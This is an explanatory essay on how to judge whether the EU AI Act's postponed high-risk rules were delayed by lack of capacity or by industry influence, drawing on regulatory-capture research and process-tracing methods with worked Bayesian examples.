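# Judging whether AI safety rules are delayed by lack of capacity or by industry influence

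## What gets delayed, and why the cause matters

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. Its high-risk rules, which cover AI used in areas such as hiring, credit, education and policing, or built into regulated products, were due to apply from August 2026. Weeks before that date, the EU adopted an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI inside products. In the recitals of the Omnibus, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blamed delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026), had already attributed the proposed delay to a year of lobbying by large technology companies and the Trump administration in *How Big Tech shaped the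 EU's roll-back of digital rights*.

Both accounts may be right. Trade associations had asked for a delay, arguing that the standards were not ready, and the official reason is largely the same. To find out why a rule is late, one first has to establish what someone promised and who was free to change it.

### Who promised what

A slip is a missed, postponed or abandoned date in a law, an official task or a company pledge. Five kinds of promise can slip.

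| Promise | Who makes it | Who can move it | What a slip usually looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bill | Leaders of a legislature or government; in the EU, the Commission | The same people, usually without a vote | No bill appears, or the bill stalls |
| A law's starting date | The legislature that passed the law | The legislature, by passing another law | A formal postponement, or weaker duties by the time the date arrives |
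| A regulator's task, such as publishing guidelines | The legislature sets it and the regulator has to do it | The legislature, though the regulator can simply be late | The date passes and nothing comes out |
| A technical standard | A standards body, when it accepts an official request | The authority that made the request | Unfinished drafts, then a new target date |
| A voluntary pledge | A company | The company alone | A quiet miss, a rewording or a withdrawal |

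These delays leave different evidence behind. A legislature that postpones a law has to vote on a text, but a regulator or standards body can be late just by not finishing its work, without anyone recording a decision. A stalled bill can leave even less evidence. In the EU a bill's first reading has no time limit, as the Council of the EU explains in *The ordinary legislative procedure*, so a proposal can sit for years without anyone breaching a deadline. Investigators seldom find explicit evidence of industry influence on such a delay, but Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl quote a court document in which Google described its success in "slowing down and delaying" one such bill, the ePrivacy Regulation, on the privacy of electronic communications.

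The Commission does publish some of the bills it promises. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, the Commission's 2025 work programme announced a set of digital simplification proposals for the last quarter of the year, and on 19 November the Commission published the proposal to postpone the high-risk rules.

Company pledges are the easiest to delay. In *AI Act*, the European Commission describes one scheme, the AI Pact, as a voluntary initiative that invites firms to comply with the Act's key obligations. A firm that falls behind on its pledge breaks no law, and it can revise the pledge without a parliamentary vote.

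Slips also differ in form, as the history of the high-risk rules shows. The standards bodies missed their deadlines twice in 2025. Parliament and the Council then formally postponed the rules and also narrowed them. The Act counts certain AI "safety components" of products as high-risk, but according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the new definition leaves out functions that only assist users or optimise performance, so long as their failure poses no risk to health or safety. The legislators also removed the Commission's duty to adopt a harmonised template for the plans by which companies monitor high-risk systems already on the market. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by September 2027. It also lost the power to give codes of practice general validity across the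 EU. A tally of dates would include the missed standards and the postponed rules but not the other changes, because a duty can be weakened without being delayed.

### How an EU law passes

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal. The European Parliament, the Council of the EU or a citizens' initiative may ask for a bill, but the Commission decides whether to draft one and must explain its decision. Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, then examine the text separately and may amend it. Both must approve an identical text before it becomes law, according to Parliament's account of the procedure. To settle their differences, negotiators from all three institutions hold informal meetings called trilogues, and Parliament and the Council must then formally approve whatever the negotiators agree. A bill can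 go through three readings, but more than 85 per cent pass at the first or early in the second, according to the Council.

The Commission can therefore only propose to postpone a law. Someone who suspects lobbying has to look at Parliament and national governments as well as the Commission, and someone who suspects a shortage of staff has to explain why Parliament and the Council accepted that as a reason. If Parliament and the Council had failed to agree, the old starting date would have stood. The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that date.

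### What a harmonised standard does

The AI Act mostly prescribes results and processes. A company that sells a high-risk system must manage its risks, use data of adequate quality and allow for human oversight, but the law leaves open much of how to do so. A harmonised standard turns such requirements into technical specifications that an engineer can follow and an inspector can check.

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes how a standard is made. The European Commission sends a request that identifies the legal provisions that need supporting standards and sets target dates. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, accept the request and give the work to a joint committee, JTC 21. The committee's drafts go through a public enquiry and a formal vote in the national standards bodies. According to the Commission's questions and answers, the committee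 includes experts from industry, society and academia, and Commission officials attend the meetings but do not draft. Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission reviews it against the law and, if satisfied, publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal.

That last step gives the standard its legal effect. A company that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof from the company to any authority that believes its system breaks the law.

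*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) notes that following a harmonised standard is voluntary, which people often overlook when arguing about delay. A company can comply without a standard, but it has to interpret the law itself, document its interpretation and accept the risk that an inspector will disagree. Missing standards therefore make a starting date expensive to meet, but not impossible. The burden is probably greater for small firms, and SME United, which represents them, wanted the starting dates tied to the standards.

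The Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI, which cover providers of broadly capable models such as OpenAI's GPTs, are a useful comparison. They have applied since August 2025 without a single harmonised standard. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), in a version from October 2026, notes that the Commission had not requested one and points companies to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity. The comparison is limited because far fewer companies build such models than sell or use high-risk systems, and model providers at least had a code of practice to use.

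### Capacity, influence and capture

A capacity shortfall is too little staff, money, expertise, time or technical groundwork to do what was promised on time. The shortfall always belongs to a particular organisation, so a diagnosis of "lack of capacity" is incomplete unless it names the organisation and what it lacked. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), which proposed the delay, estimated that new tasks for the Commission's AI Office, the unit that enforces parts of the Act, would need 53 full-time posts, 15 of which the Commission could fill by moving existing staff. Those posts would do little to help with the late standards, which CEN and CENELEC write, or the late national authorities, which the member states have to set up.

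Industry influence is pressure, information or access from regulated firms that changes what officials decide, or when. Lobbying is the attempt to bring about such a change, through means such as meetings, position papers and draft amendments, and much of it changes nothing. Influence can also work without any explicit request, because officials who regulate a fast-moving technology need someone to explain it to them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to the dominant technology companies for expertise, and those companies have a stake in the answer. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied a US Senate subcommittee's 2023 and 2024 hearings on AI oversight and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Leach argues that they used their accounts of what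 AI had done and would do to make the case for particular kinds of regulation. The lopsided witness list is good evidence of access, but weaker evidence that any senator decided differently as a result.

Officials may also want a delay for reasons of their own. When the Council of the EU gave its final approval, its press release, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), presented the AI Omnibus as a step towards a more competitive Europe. A Reuters report by Mukherjee and Meijer (2025), *Commission proposes delay to AI Act to 2027 in 'digital Omnibus' proposal*, also listed competitiveness among the Commission's aims, along with heading off criticism from Big Tech. A government may want to help business as a matter of settled policy, in response to pressure, or through some mixture of the two, and a press release is not enough evidence to tell which.

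Regulatory capture is a more serious accusation than influence. For judging delays, it is more useful to define capture narrowly, as the consistent direction of regulation towards the regulated industry's interest and away from the public's. The economist Ernesto Dal Bó, whom *Law Proofing the Future* cites, uses the term more broadly for any process by which special interests affect what the state does, which would include every successful lobbying visit. One postponed date cannot establish capture in the narrower sense, though a long run of decisions might. *Law Proofing the Future* also includes a warning that lawmakers in a hurry to protect the public from AI may instead expose the public to capture, so a law that arrives on time does not prove that lawmakers acted independently of industry.

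### Why the remedy depends on the cause

If the standards were late because the committee had too few experts, money should help. The European Commission already funds StandICT.eu, a fellowship programme that has paid more than €7 million to over 900 European standards experts, and separate grants to CEN and CENELEC can cover secretariat work or outside specialists. In the AI Omnibus, the European Union also calls for enough permanent expert staff at the AI Office, though only in a recital and subject to the budget. A more realistic timetable might help as much as more funding or staff.

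None of this would speed up a rule that officials had delayed under pressure from companies. The new staff would work for superiors who had already decided to wait. Reducing industry influence requires other remedies: disclosing who met whom and what they asked for, hearing consumer groups and independent experts on the same terms as firms, and setting deadlines that are harder to change.

The Commission's first proposal for the new starting date illustrates how a wrong diagnosis can make things worse. The high-risk rules would apply some months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available, with backstop dates on which they would apply even if the preparations were unfinished. This is sensible if unfinished groundwork is causing the delay, because the rules would start when people can reasonably follow them. But it is risky if the cause is industry pressure,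 because industry experts sit on the committee that writes the standards, and their employers would gain time from every month of slow drafting until the backstop date.

Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which guard against that risk but create another. If the standards are still missing in December 2027, companies will have to meet their duties with little guidance, or legislators will have to postpone again. Niestadt reports that CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the same two dates, so choosing fixed dates is not in itself a measure against industry.

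Whether a delay was justified is a separate question from what caused it. Firms can lobby for a postponement that was sensible anyway, and a real lack of capacity can result from a government's failure to hire staff. Daniel Schnurr of the think tank CERRE called the longer timeline reasonable, while the European consumer organisation BEUC objected to it. A reader can agree with either without knowing who lobbied whom. Whether the delay was justified depends on the harm done by waiting and on how officials use the time.

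The EU's own accounting covers only part of this. The Commission estimated that the new timeline would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did no separate impact assessment, arguing that the changes were technical and that it had no policy options to meaningfully compare, so it never formally weighed this delay against a shorter one. Some effects will also outlast the delay. High-risk systems that reach the market before the rules apply can generally stay on sale without meeting them, as long as their design does not change significantly, so a later start allows more systems to qualify for this exemption.

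Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the high-risk rules demand too much, regards the changes as mostly cosmetic and says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU only gave itself more time. On that view, the postponement was poor policy even if industry influence played no part in making the standards late.

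## Setting out the possible explanations and what each predicts

A delay has at least six possible explanations, so evidence against lobbying does not establish a lack of capacity, or vice versa. People arguing about a delay usually consider only these two and count evidence against one as evidence for the other. But even if an investigator showed that no company contributed to the delay in the AI Act's technical standards, the standards committee may have had plenty of experts and a deadline that nobody could have met. The finding would also not explain why Parliament and the Council postponed the law, since a new political majority or a foreign threat could have led them to do so whatever state the standards were in.

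### Six explanations

The plainest is a capacity shortfall: the organisation wanted to keep the date, and could have kept it with reasonable resources.

A timetable can also be unrealistic from the day legislators write it. More money then does little to help meet the deadline. Doubling the number of experts on a standards committee, for example, does not halve the length of the public enquiry. In that case, the legislators who chose the date made the mistake, not the organisation that missed it.

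Where industry influence is the cause, officials could have kept the date and, but for the firms, would have done so.

In an induced shortfall, the organisation really could not deliver, partly because of industry or political pressure. Firms might persuade a legislature to cut a regulator's budget, or might slow down a committee on which their own experts sit. A politician who dislikes a rule can do much the same by leaving posts vacant.

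Another government may press for the delay, as campaign groups say the Trump administration did over the AI Act. This overlaps with industry influence when firms have asked their own government to apply that pressure. But governments also have their own aims, and officials who yield to a foreign government may be more concerned about tariffs or defence than about the cost of compliance.

Officials can also change their minds, or an election can replace them. Legislators who come to believe that a rule does more harm than good can postpone it without being lobbied, though they may find it easier to blame the standards.

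Several of these explanations can apply to the same delay. The table shows what we would expect to see if each were the main cause. A stopgap here is any easily arranged substitute for unfinished groundwork, such as interim guidance or a period in which inspectors advise firms before starting to fine them.

| Main cause | When the date moves | Who asks first | What moves | Cheap stopgaps | When resources arrive |
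|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity shortfall | After missed milestones and requests for staff | The organisation doing the work | Duties that depend on the unfinished work | Officials use them | Work speeds up |
| Industry influence | After a campaign by firms, even if preparations are on schedule | Firms or trade associations | The duties that cost those firms most, ready or not | Officials decline or neglect them | Little changes, and officials find another reason to wait |
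| Induced shortfall | Some time after a budget cut, a hiring freeze or obstruction | The organisation asks for help early, and opponents cite the shortage later | Duties that depend on the weakened organisation | Officials try them and opponents resist | Work speeds up, if opponents let the resources through |
| Pressure from another government | Around trade talks, threats or summits | Foreign officials | Duties that fall on that country's firms | They make little difference | Little changes while the pressure lasts |
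| Change of mind or of majority | After an election, a new leader or a new programme | The new leadership | Whatever conflicts with the new programme, ready or not | Nobody looks for them | Little changes |
| Unrealistic timetable | Near the deadline, after warnings that go back to the drafting | Technical experts, often before the law passes | All work of the same kind, including work that no firm opposes | Officials use them | Work speeds up only slightly |

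Timing is the easiest of these to check, but it is also the most easily misread. Firms lobby hardest when a delay already looks possible, so a burst of meetings just before the decision is consistent with almost every explanation in the table. An early request for delay is stronger evidence, but it can also mislead, because a standards body may warn officials privately months before a trade association writes its public letter.

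Which provisions legislators delay or change is usually better evidence. Late standards can explain why legislators postponed duties that depend on those standards. They do not easily explain a change such as the AI Omnibus's narrower definition of a safety component, which would be just as narrow if every standard were finished. Industry influence and a change of mind are more plausible explanations for that change, but readers cannot tell from the text alone which is correct.

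Officials who want a rule to start on time but lack the capacity to prepare for it have good reason to try a stopgap. For example, the general-purpose AI rules started with a code of practice instead of a harmonised standard. If officials reject a stopgap that would have taken little work, a lack of capacity explains less of the delay. However, some stopgaps take more work than they seem to, and the people who would write the interim guidance are often already behind on their other work.

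The effect of added resources on a regulator's progress is strong evidence, but it comes late. If new staff speed up the work, then the regulator was short of staff. This doesn't show why it was short, and a shortage that industry caused may look the same at this point as one that arose innocently.

### Unable or unwilling

Political scientists have long argued over whether governments break international rules because they cannot comply or because they do not want to. EU law gives them unusually good data. When the Commission believes that a member state is breaking EU law and talks have failed, it sends a "reasoned opinion", a formal statement of the breach. It can then take the state to the EU's Court of Justice and, if the state ignores the judgment, ask the court to fine it.

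*Opinions, Referrals, and Judgments* (Börzel, Hofmann and Panke, 2009) describes three approaches to explaining why states break or comply with rules. On the enforcement approach, states break rules deliberately when the burden of complying outweighs the benefit. A powerful state's cases might then last longer, because it can withstand sanctions, or end sooner, because it can deter the Commission from pursuing it. On the management approach, most violations are involuntary and happen because the state lacks money or an efficient civil service, or because too many bodies can veto the necessary decisions. On the legitimacy approach, states comply when their people respect the rule of law and support the institution that made the rule.

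In *Obstinate and Inefficient*, Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues (2010) tested the three approaches on more than 6,300 violations and found that enforcement and management had to be combined to explain them. Powerful states were the most likely to break European law, while small countries with efficient bureaucracies complied best. The United Kingdom, then a member, and Italy had similar political power, but Italy's bureaucracy was far less efficient and its compliance record much worse. Comparing two states of similar power is a good way to see how much capacity matters, and the same method works for delays.

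The 2009 study followed cases after the Commission had found a state in breach. Between 1978 and 1999 the Commission sent the twelve oldest member states 5,285 reasoned opinions. It referred 1,646 of those cases to the Court, which ruled on 808, and 115 went back a second time because the state had still not complied. Italy, France, Belgium and Greece accounted for 49.4 per cent of the reasoned opinions but 67.3 per cent of the cases in which a state was slow to obey a first judgment. States with more capacity were better able to avoid and end unintended violations, while more powerful states could withstand long proceedings. So an organisation's behaviour after a formal warning is informative, although a weak administration can also struggle to fix a breach it regrets.

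Börzel's *Why Noncompliance* (2021) extended the data to more than 13,300 violations recorded up to March 2019, again counting reasoned opinions. Börzel explained the violations by power, capacity and politicisation. Power is a state's ability to get its way against resistance, for instance through its votes in the Council and its contributions to the EU budget. Capacity is a state's resources and how efficiently its bureaucracy uses them. Politicisation is the extent to which the costs of complying cause political conflict at home. Börzel uses public Euroscepticism as one sign of how likely such conflict is.

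Each of these matters both when states negotiate a law and when they carry it out. Denmark has few votes, but its negotiators can credibly warn that a sceptical public will not accept an expensive law, so they often get a cheaper one, which an efficient bureaucracy then applies. Italy has the power to resist enforcement but lacks the administrative capacity to comply, and it has the worst compliance record in the Union. The finding that Eurosceptic countries comply better than enthusiastic ones is hard to explain with the legitimacy approach.

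Börzel also found that violations had been declining since the mid-1990s. Newer EU laws more often amend existing ones, so they cost less to carry out, and the Commission adopts many of them under delegated powers, with little parliamentary conflict. Environmental law and justice and home affairs have the most violations, while competition and agriculture have far fewer. Laws that harmonise national standards to protect people from market failures are especially costly to carry out. The AI Act's high-risk rules are more like these laws than like farm policy, so some trouble in carrying them out was likely even if no company had lobbied.

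This research applies only partly to delays in AI rules. It considers the power of states, not firms, so it shows that unwillingness and incapacity both matter but doesn't measure lobbying. The data cover only the violations that the Commission detected and chose to pursue, which Börzel accepts may be a small share of the total. Such a dataset could include a member state's failure to set up its AI authority on time, but it would exclude the AI Omnibus because a formal postponement breaks no law.

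### How much proof a charge of capture needs

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that observers diagnose capture far too easily, often from little more than the fact that an industry came out ahead. Almost any regulation makes some firms better off than others, so anyone who goes looking for winners will find them. Carpenter and Moss want an accuser to supply three things:

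- an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to dispute and refute;
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action by the industry, intended to bring about the shift and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A motive, a boast or a prediction does not meet this standard. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the older the commission grew, the more it would take the railroads' view. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter proves only that one interested observer expected the railroads to capture the commission, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that they did. Similarly, Google's court document about the ePrivacy Regulation is good evidence of intent and action, but weaker evidence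 that the bill would otherwise have moved faster.

Some well-known cases look different once historians check the record. In 1927 the US Federal Radio Commission declined to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting, and later scholars attributed this to established stations that wanted to keep out competitors. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to the same book, report that a re-examination found essentially no evidence for this explanation, and that every major interest group, from listeners to manufacturers, supported the decision. They also describe a study of the Minerals Management Service, the US offshore drilling regulator that became notorious after the Deepwater Horizon spill of 2010. It found that industry did influence the agency, but so did voters and elected legislators who wanted more drilling, an influence that an analysis limited to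 incapacity and capture would have missed.

The editors also separate weak from strong capture. Capture is weak if the regulation is still worth having after subtracting both its costs and the loss that capture causes from its benefits, and strong if it is not. For example, a rule with benefits of 100 and costs of 60 is still worth having if capture causes a loss of 30, but not if the loss is 50. The type most relevant to delay is what they call corrosive capture, in which firms make regulation less strict or less costly than the law intended or the public interest requires. If the high-risk rules are worth having, postponing them by sixteen months would probably be weak capture at most, because they still apply afterwards.

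This standard is very demanding. Wallach, in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, points out that its editors, Carpenter and Moss, hardly claim to have found a case that meets it. Their nearest example is the Civil Aeronautics Board, the abolished US airline regulator, and even there they call the proof elusive. They accept that they may miss real cases and think that false accusations are the more common error. Shapiro (2012), in *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, would use a much lower standard and presume capture whenever an agency consistently adopts the health, safety and environmental policies that regulated firms propose.

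An investigator studying a single missed date can leave much of this dispute for later. Tai (2019) recommends analysing industry influence separately from social harm instead of combining both under the word "capture". The investigator then doesn't have to prove what the public interest required before asking whether firms changed the date, but still needs evidence that firms acted and that their actions had an effect.

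### How a lack of expertise produces influence

Firms can also get their way without corrupting or intimidating anyone. *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture* (McCarty 2013) starts from the debate over financial reform after the 2007 crisis. Some reformers wanted governments to break up the large banks, and their opponents wanted governments to stay out. A middle group wanted to keep the industry's basic structure but give regulators more capacity and power. The middle group largely won, but its approach works only if regulators can learn enough about the industry to supervise it.

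McCarty developed the argument into a formal model in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In the model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm holds most of the knowledge about what different policies would do, and the agency can learn only by monitoring how the firm regulates itself. The main result is that the more complex the subject, the closer the outcome is to what the firm wants.

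In a much simpler version with invented numbers, the strictness of a rule's effects is measured on a scale from 0 to 10. The regulator wants 7 and the firm wants 4. The regulator can write the rule alone and aim for 7, but it understands the technology imperfectly, so the result will typically miss by some amount *e* in either direction. Or it can accept a proposal from the firm, which knows exactly what its proposal will do and can demonstrate it. If the regulator's loss is the square of the miss, writing the rule alone gives an average loss of *e*², and accepting a proposal that yields *x* gives a loss of (7 − *x*)². The regulator therefore does at least as well by accepting any proposal within *e* of 7 as by writing the rule alone.

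The firm can therefore get a 6 if *e* is 1, a 5 if *e* is 2, and the 4 it wants if *e* is 3 or more. Nobody in this example lies or takes a bribe, and the regulator always does the best it can for the public. Training that cut the regulator's error from 3 to 1.5 would raise the outcome from 4 to 5.5, even if the firm's wishes and lobbying stayed the same.

The same reasoning applies to dates. An official who cannot judge how long a company needs to test a hiring system has to rely on the company's estimate or risk choosing a date that keeps useful products off the market. If the official accepts the estimate and the date moves, both lack of capacity and industry influence have contributed, so it would be a mistake to treat them as competing explanations.

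Moss and Carpenter draw two lessons from McCarty's work. The first is that an outcome that favours industry may still be better for the public than either a ban or no regulation, so it does not by itself prove capture. The second is that an honest agency that lacks information can look just like a corrupt one from outside, a problem they call observational equivalence. Corruption and lack of information need very different remedies. Dividing responsibility among several agencies makes collusion harder, because a firm has to win over more people, but if the problem is ignorance, it spreads scarce expertise even more thinly and makes the agencies more dependent on industry. McCarty suggests giving regulators training and careers that depend less on the industry.

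In the 2017 model, the firm invests less in regulating itself when the agency's aims differ from its own, because it fears that the agency will use what it learns against the firm. A tougher regulator may therefore have less to learn from. Wallach notes that in the earlier model, a legislature may even prefer an agency that sympathises with the industry.

Wallach also objects to that earlier model's assumptions that enough spending will produce accurate knowledge of a regulation's effects, and that firms fully understand the social costs of their own behaviour. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI, where developers are often surprised by how their systems behave in use. If the firm is also uncertain, its estimate of how long compliance will take deserves less deference than the model implies. Complexity also doesn't always make regulators depend on firms for information. Moss and Carpenter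 cite American drug regulation as an area where regulation itself generates enough information to overcome this dependence.

### How politics produces a lack of capacity

In McCarty's account, the lack of expertise comes first and the influence follows. The reverse can also happen, when political decisions create the lack of expertise.

*Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity* (Bednar, 2025) studies how US federal agencies make rules. It defines capacity as the expertise, experience and teamwork that let an agency choose between policies and complete the required procedures. The study combines a survey of federal executives with more than 115 million personnel records and over 5,000 rulemakings from three presidencies. Capacity varied more between agencies than people often assume, and low-capacity agencies were less likely to finish the rules they had started, even after the study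 accounted for presidential control and priorities. Presidents had considerable influence over what agencies worked on, but the usual means of control did little to get rules finished in low-capacity agencies.

Bednar argues that efforts to increase control can reduce capacity. Career officials who lose autonomy and a say over policy have less reason to stay or build expertise, and the agency may struggle to replace them. His examples include President Trump's plan, first ordered in October 2020 as Schedule F, to remove civil-service protections from officials who work on policy. He also cites Supreme Court rulings that strike down limits on the president's power to dismiss agency heads. The agencies with the highest capacity are often those most insulated from politics, such as independent commissions.

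On this account the damage is largely unintended, and it hurts presidents too, because repealing a rule takes as much procedure as writing one. Bednar also cites an unpublished 2019 paper by Annie Benn, who theorises that presidents who want a smaller government have an incentive to undermine capacity on purpose. An induced shortfall can therefore be deliberate or a side effect. Which one it is matters much more for assigning blame than for diagnosing the delay, because political pressure helped create the shortage either way.

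Bednar's evidence is strongest on the link between low capacity and unfinished rules. It concerns presidents and American agencies, and does not directly support the idea that companies create shortages to delay regulation. That idea is plausible, since firms in McCarty's model can gain from a regulator that knows little, but Carpenter and Moss do not accept plausibility as proof.

### Tracing the cause of a shortfall

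A proven shortfall in capacity may itself be the result of industry influence. A member state might have no working AI authority on the day the law requires one, and the responsible ministry might show that it had four people for a job that needed thirty. The cause could be a finance ministry that cut every department by the same percentage, a labour market in which nobody with the right skills would work for a civil-service salary, or a minister who turned down a request for staff after meeting companies that wanted the law delayed. Only the minister's refusal suggests an induced shortfall, and then only if the meetings affected the decision. The investigator has to find the decision that caused the shortfall, establish who made it, and ask what that person would have done without pressure from industry.

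A serious objection to this is that no evidence can count against the influence theory if both a shortage and an abundance of staff support it. Someone convinced that industry caused a delay can accept every document showing that the standards were unfinished or the staff missing, and answer that industry must have arranged that too. Engstrom (2013) makes a related complaint about loose notions of capture that involve influence through ideas rather than money. Capture in this sense starts to look like ordinary debate, in which some ideas win and others lose. Wallach adds that an accusation of capture tends to end debate, because the accuser can dismiss anyone who disagrees as a tool of special interests.

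The answer is to require a specific claim. "Industry weakened the regulator" is too vague to test. "The committee cut twenty posts from the budget at the request of a named trade association" can turn out to be false. Several findings would count against an induced shortfall:

- The shortage began before the firms or politicians in question took any interest in the rule.
- The organisation received the money and posts that it had asked for, and still could not fill the posts or finish the work.
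- The firms lobbied for the regulator or the standards body to have more staff. This is not conclusive, since a firm may want faster approvals and weaker rules at the same time.
- Similar bodies ran just as late on work that no firm opposed. If European standards on uncontroversial subjects take equally long, the late AI standards need no special explanation.
- What was missing did not exist anywhere. No budget decision explains the lack of a test method that researchers have yet to invent.

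A lack of evidence can also count against an explanation, but only where evidence would probably have survived. If a budget committee keeps full minutes and publishes every submission, and none of them mentions the regulator's funding, it is less likely that firms got that funding cut. If the decision was made in a phone call that nobody had to record, the lack of evidence means very little. An investigator who finds a real shortage but no sign of what produced it should record a capacity shortfall of unknown cause, and treat influence as unproven until someone can identify a decision it changed.

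## Weighing the evidence for one explanation against another

Investigators rarely find a document that settles why a rule is late. They usually have several clues of uneven quality, some suggesting a lack of capacity and others industry influence. Process tracing is a method for weighing such clues. The investigator takes a single event, lists the rival explanations, asks what traces each would have left, and looks for those traces.

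### Four tests

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera (1997), in *Hypotheses, Laws, and Theories*, sorts tests of an explanation by two properties of the prediction being tested. A prediction is certain if the explanation could hardly be true if the prediction failed, and unique if no other known explanation makes it. Both properties are matters of degree, but combining their extremes gives four types of test.

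| Test | Certain | Unique | If the clue turns up | If it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | No | No | The explanation gains a little | It loses a little |
| Hoop | Yes | No | It survives, with little added support | It fails |
| Smoking gun | No | Yes | It gains strong support | It loses a little |
| Doubly decisive | Yes | Yes | It gains strong support and its rivals fail | It fails |

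Suppose a legislature has postponed a law, saying that the regulator had not finished its guidance. An investigator finds that the regulator advertised the same technical job three times. This straw-in-the-wind evidence slightly favours a capacity shortfall, but the regulator may have offered poor pay for a job it was in no hurry to fill.

The official explanation must also pass a hoop test, which requires that the guidance was unfinished when the legislature voted. If the regulator had already approved the final text, unfinished guidance did not cause the postponement. If the text was still a draft, the explanation remains possible, but so do others, because officials under pressure from firms can also leave guidance unfinished.

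If a minister told the regulator by email to hold back finished guidance until a named trade association was happy with it, that email would be near-conclusive evidence of industry influence. Few ministers put such instructions in writing, so the absence of such an email is only weak evidence against industry influence.

Van Evera's example of a doubly decisive test is a bank's security camera, which identifies the robbers and clears everyone else. The nearest equivalent here might be a full recording of the private meeting at which ministers chose the new date. Such evidence is rare, but Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, shows how several weaker tests can together support one explanation and eliminate the others. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", a racehorse trainer dies of a blow to the head. Hoop tests rule out a suspicious visitor and suicide, and several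 minor clues then suggest that the horse kicked him. Elimination works only if the list of possible explanations is complete, which is a good reason to start with six explanations for a delay rather than two.

Collier also warns against applying the four labels rigidly, because the same clue can be a different test under different assumptions. A surgical knife found on the dead trainer is close to proof that he meant to injure the horse if such knives are extremely unusual, but only suggestive if they are not. Legislators chose the same dates for the high-risk rules that CCIA Europe requested. That match would be fairly strong evidence of influence if the association had thought of the dates first, but almost worthless if it had copied them from an official draft.

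### From tests to probabilities

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, would drop the four labels. They argue that the strength of evidence is always a matter of degree, and that the useful measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable a clue is under one explanation than under another. To estimate it, the investigator supposes that each explanation in turn is true and asks how surprising the clue would be.

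They tried this on Fairfield's own research into a 2005 reform in Chile that abolished a tax subsidy for the rich. Fairfield argued that the right-wing opposition gave way because the president had publicly linked the subsidy to inequality during an election campaign. Members of the governing coalition told her that they had considered abolishing it several times before but dropped the idea each time because the right resisted.

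One rival explanation was that Chile's institutions encourage parties to cooperate. But those institutions had been the same during the earlier failures, so Fairfield and Charman judged the clue 1,000 times more probable under Fairfield's explanation than under this rival. Another rival was that the right's wealthy supporters had less to lose by 2005. They judged the same clue only about twice as probable under Fairfield's explanation as under that one. A claim of "strong evidence of lobbying" is therefore incomplete unless it names the alternative explanation.

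Fairfield and Charman suggest a ratio of about 1,000 as the standard for decisive evidence, and many apparent smoking guns fall far short of it. They cite an example from another methodologist, Andrew Bennett, in which investigators have a 20% chance of finding the clue if the explanation is true and a 5% chance if it is false, a ratio of only 4. If the explanation initially has a 40% probability, finding the clue raises that to 73%, and not finding it lowers it to 36%.

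These figures come from Bayes' rule:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E)

P(H) is the probability of explanation H before the investigator learns of clue E, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. P(E | H) is the probability of the clue if H is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the clue, the sum of P(H) × P(E | H) over every explanation on the list. This sum is correct only if exactly one of them is true.

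### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a legislature has postponed a rule, and an investigator considers four explanations: a capacity shortfall alone, industry influence alone, both, or neither. An induced shortfall, which industry helped to create, counts as "both". "Neither" covers everything else, such as a change of government. The investigator starts by giving each explanation a 25% probability.

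The first clue is that the regulator asked for more staff before any firm began to lobby. The investigator puts the probability of this at 0.6 if a shortage contributed to the delay and still 0.2 if it did not, since regulators often ask for staff anyway. The second clue is that the new date is the one a trade association had requested. The investigator puts the probability of this at 0.6 if industry contributed and still 0.2 if it did not, since legislators tend to choose from a few convenient dates and might have picked this one by chance. The investigator also assumes that the two clues are independent under any given explanation.

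| Explanation | Start | Clue 1 | Clue 2 | Product | Result | Result if clue 2 counts twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity alone | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.03 | 18.75% | 7.5% |
| Influence alone | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 18.75% | 22.5% |
| Both | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.09 | 56.25% | 67.5% |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 6.25% | 2.5% |

Each explanation's new probability is its product divided by the total of the four products, 0.16. "Both" rises to about 56%, the two single causes fall to about 19% each, and "neither" falls to about 6%. An investigator who considered only the two single causes would have given each 50%, might have concluded that the clues cancelled out, and would have missed "both", the most probable explanation.

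A clue can also make an explanation less probable without contradicting it. An early request for staff is consistent with industry influence alone, but this first clue by itself lowers the probability of that explanation from 25% to 12.5%, because the explanations that involve a shortage account for the request better.

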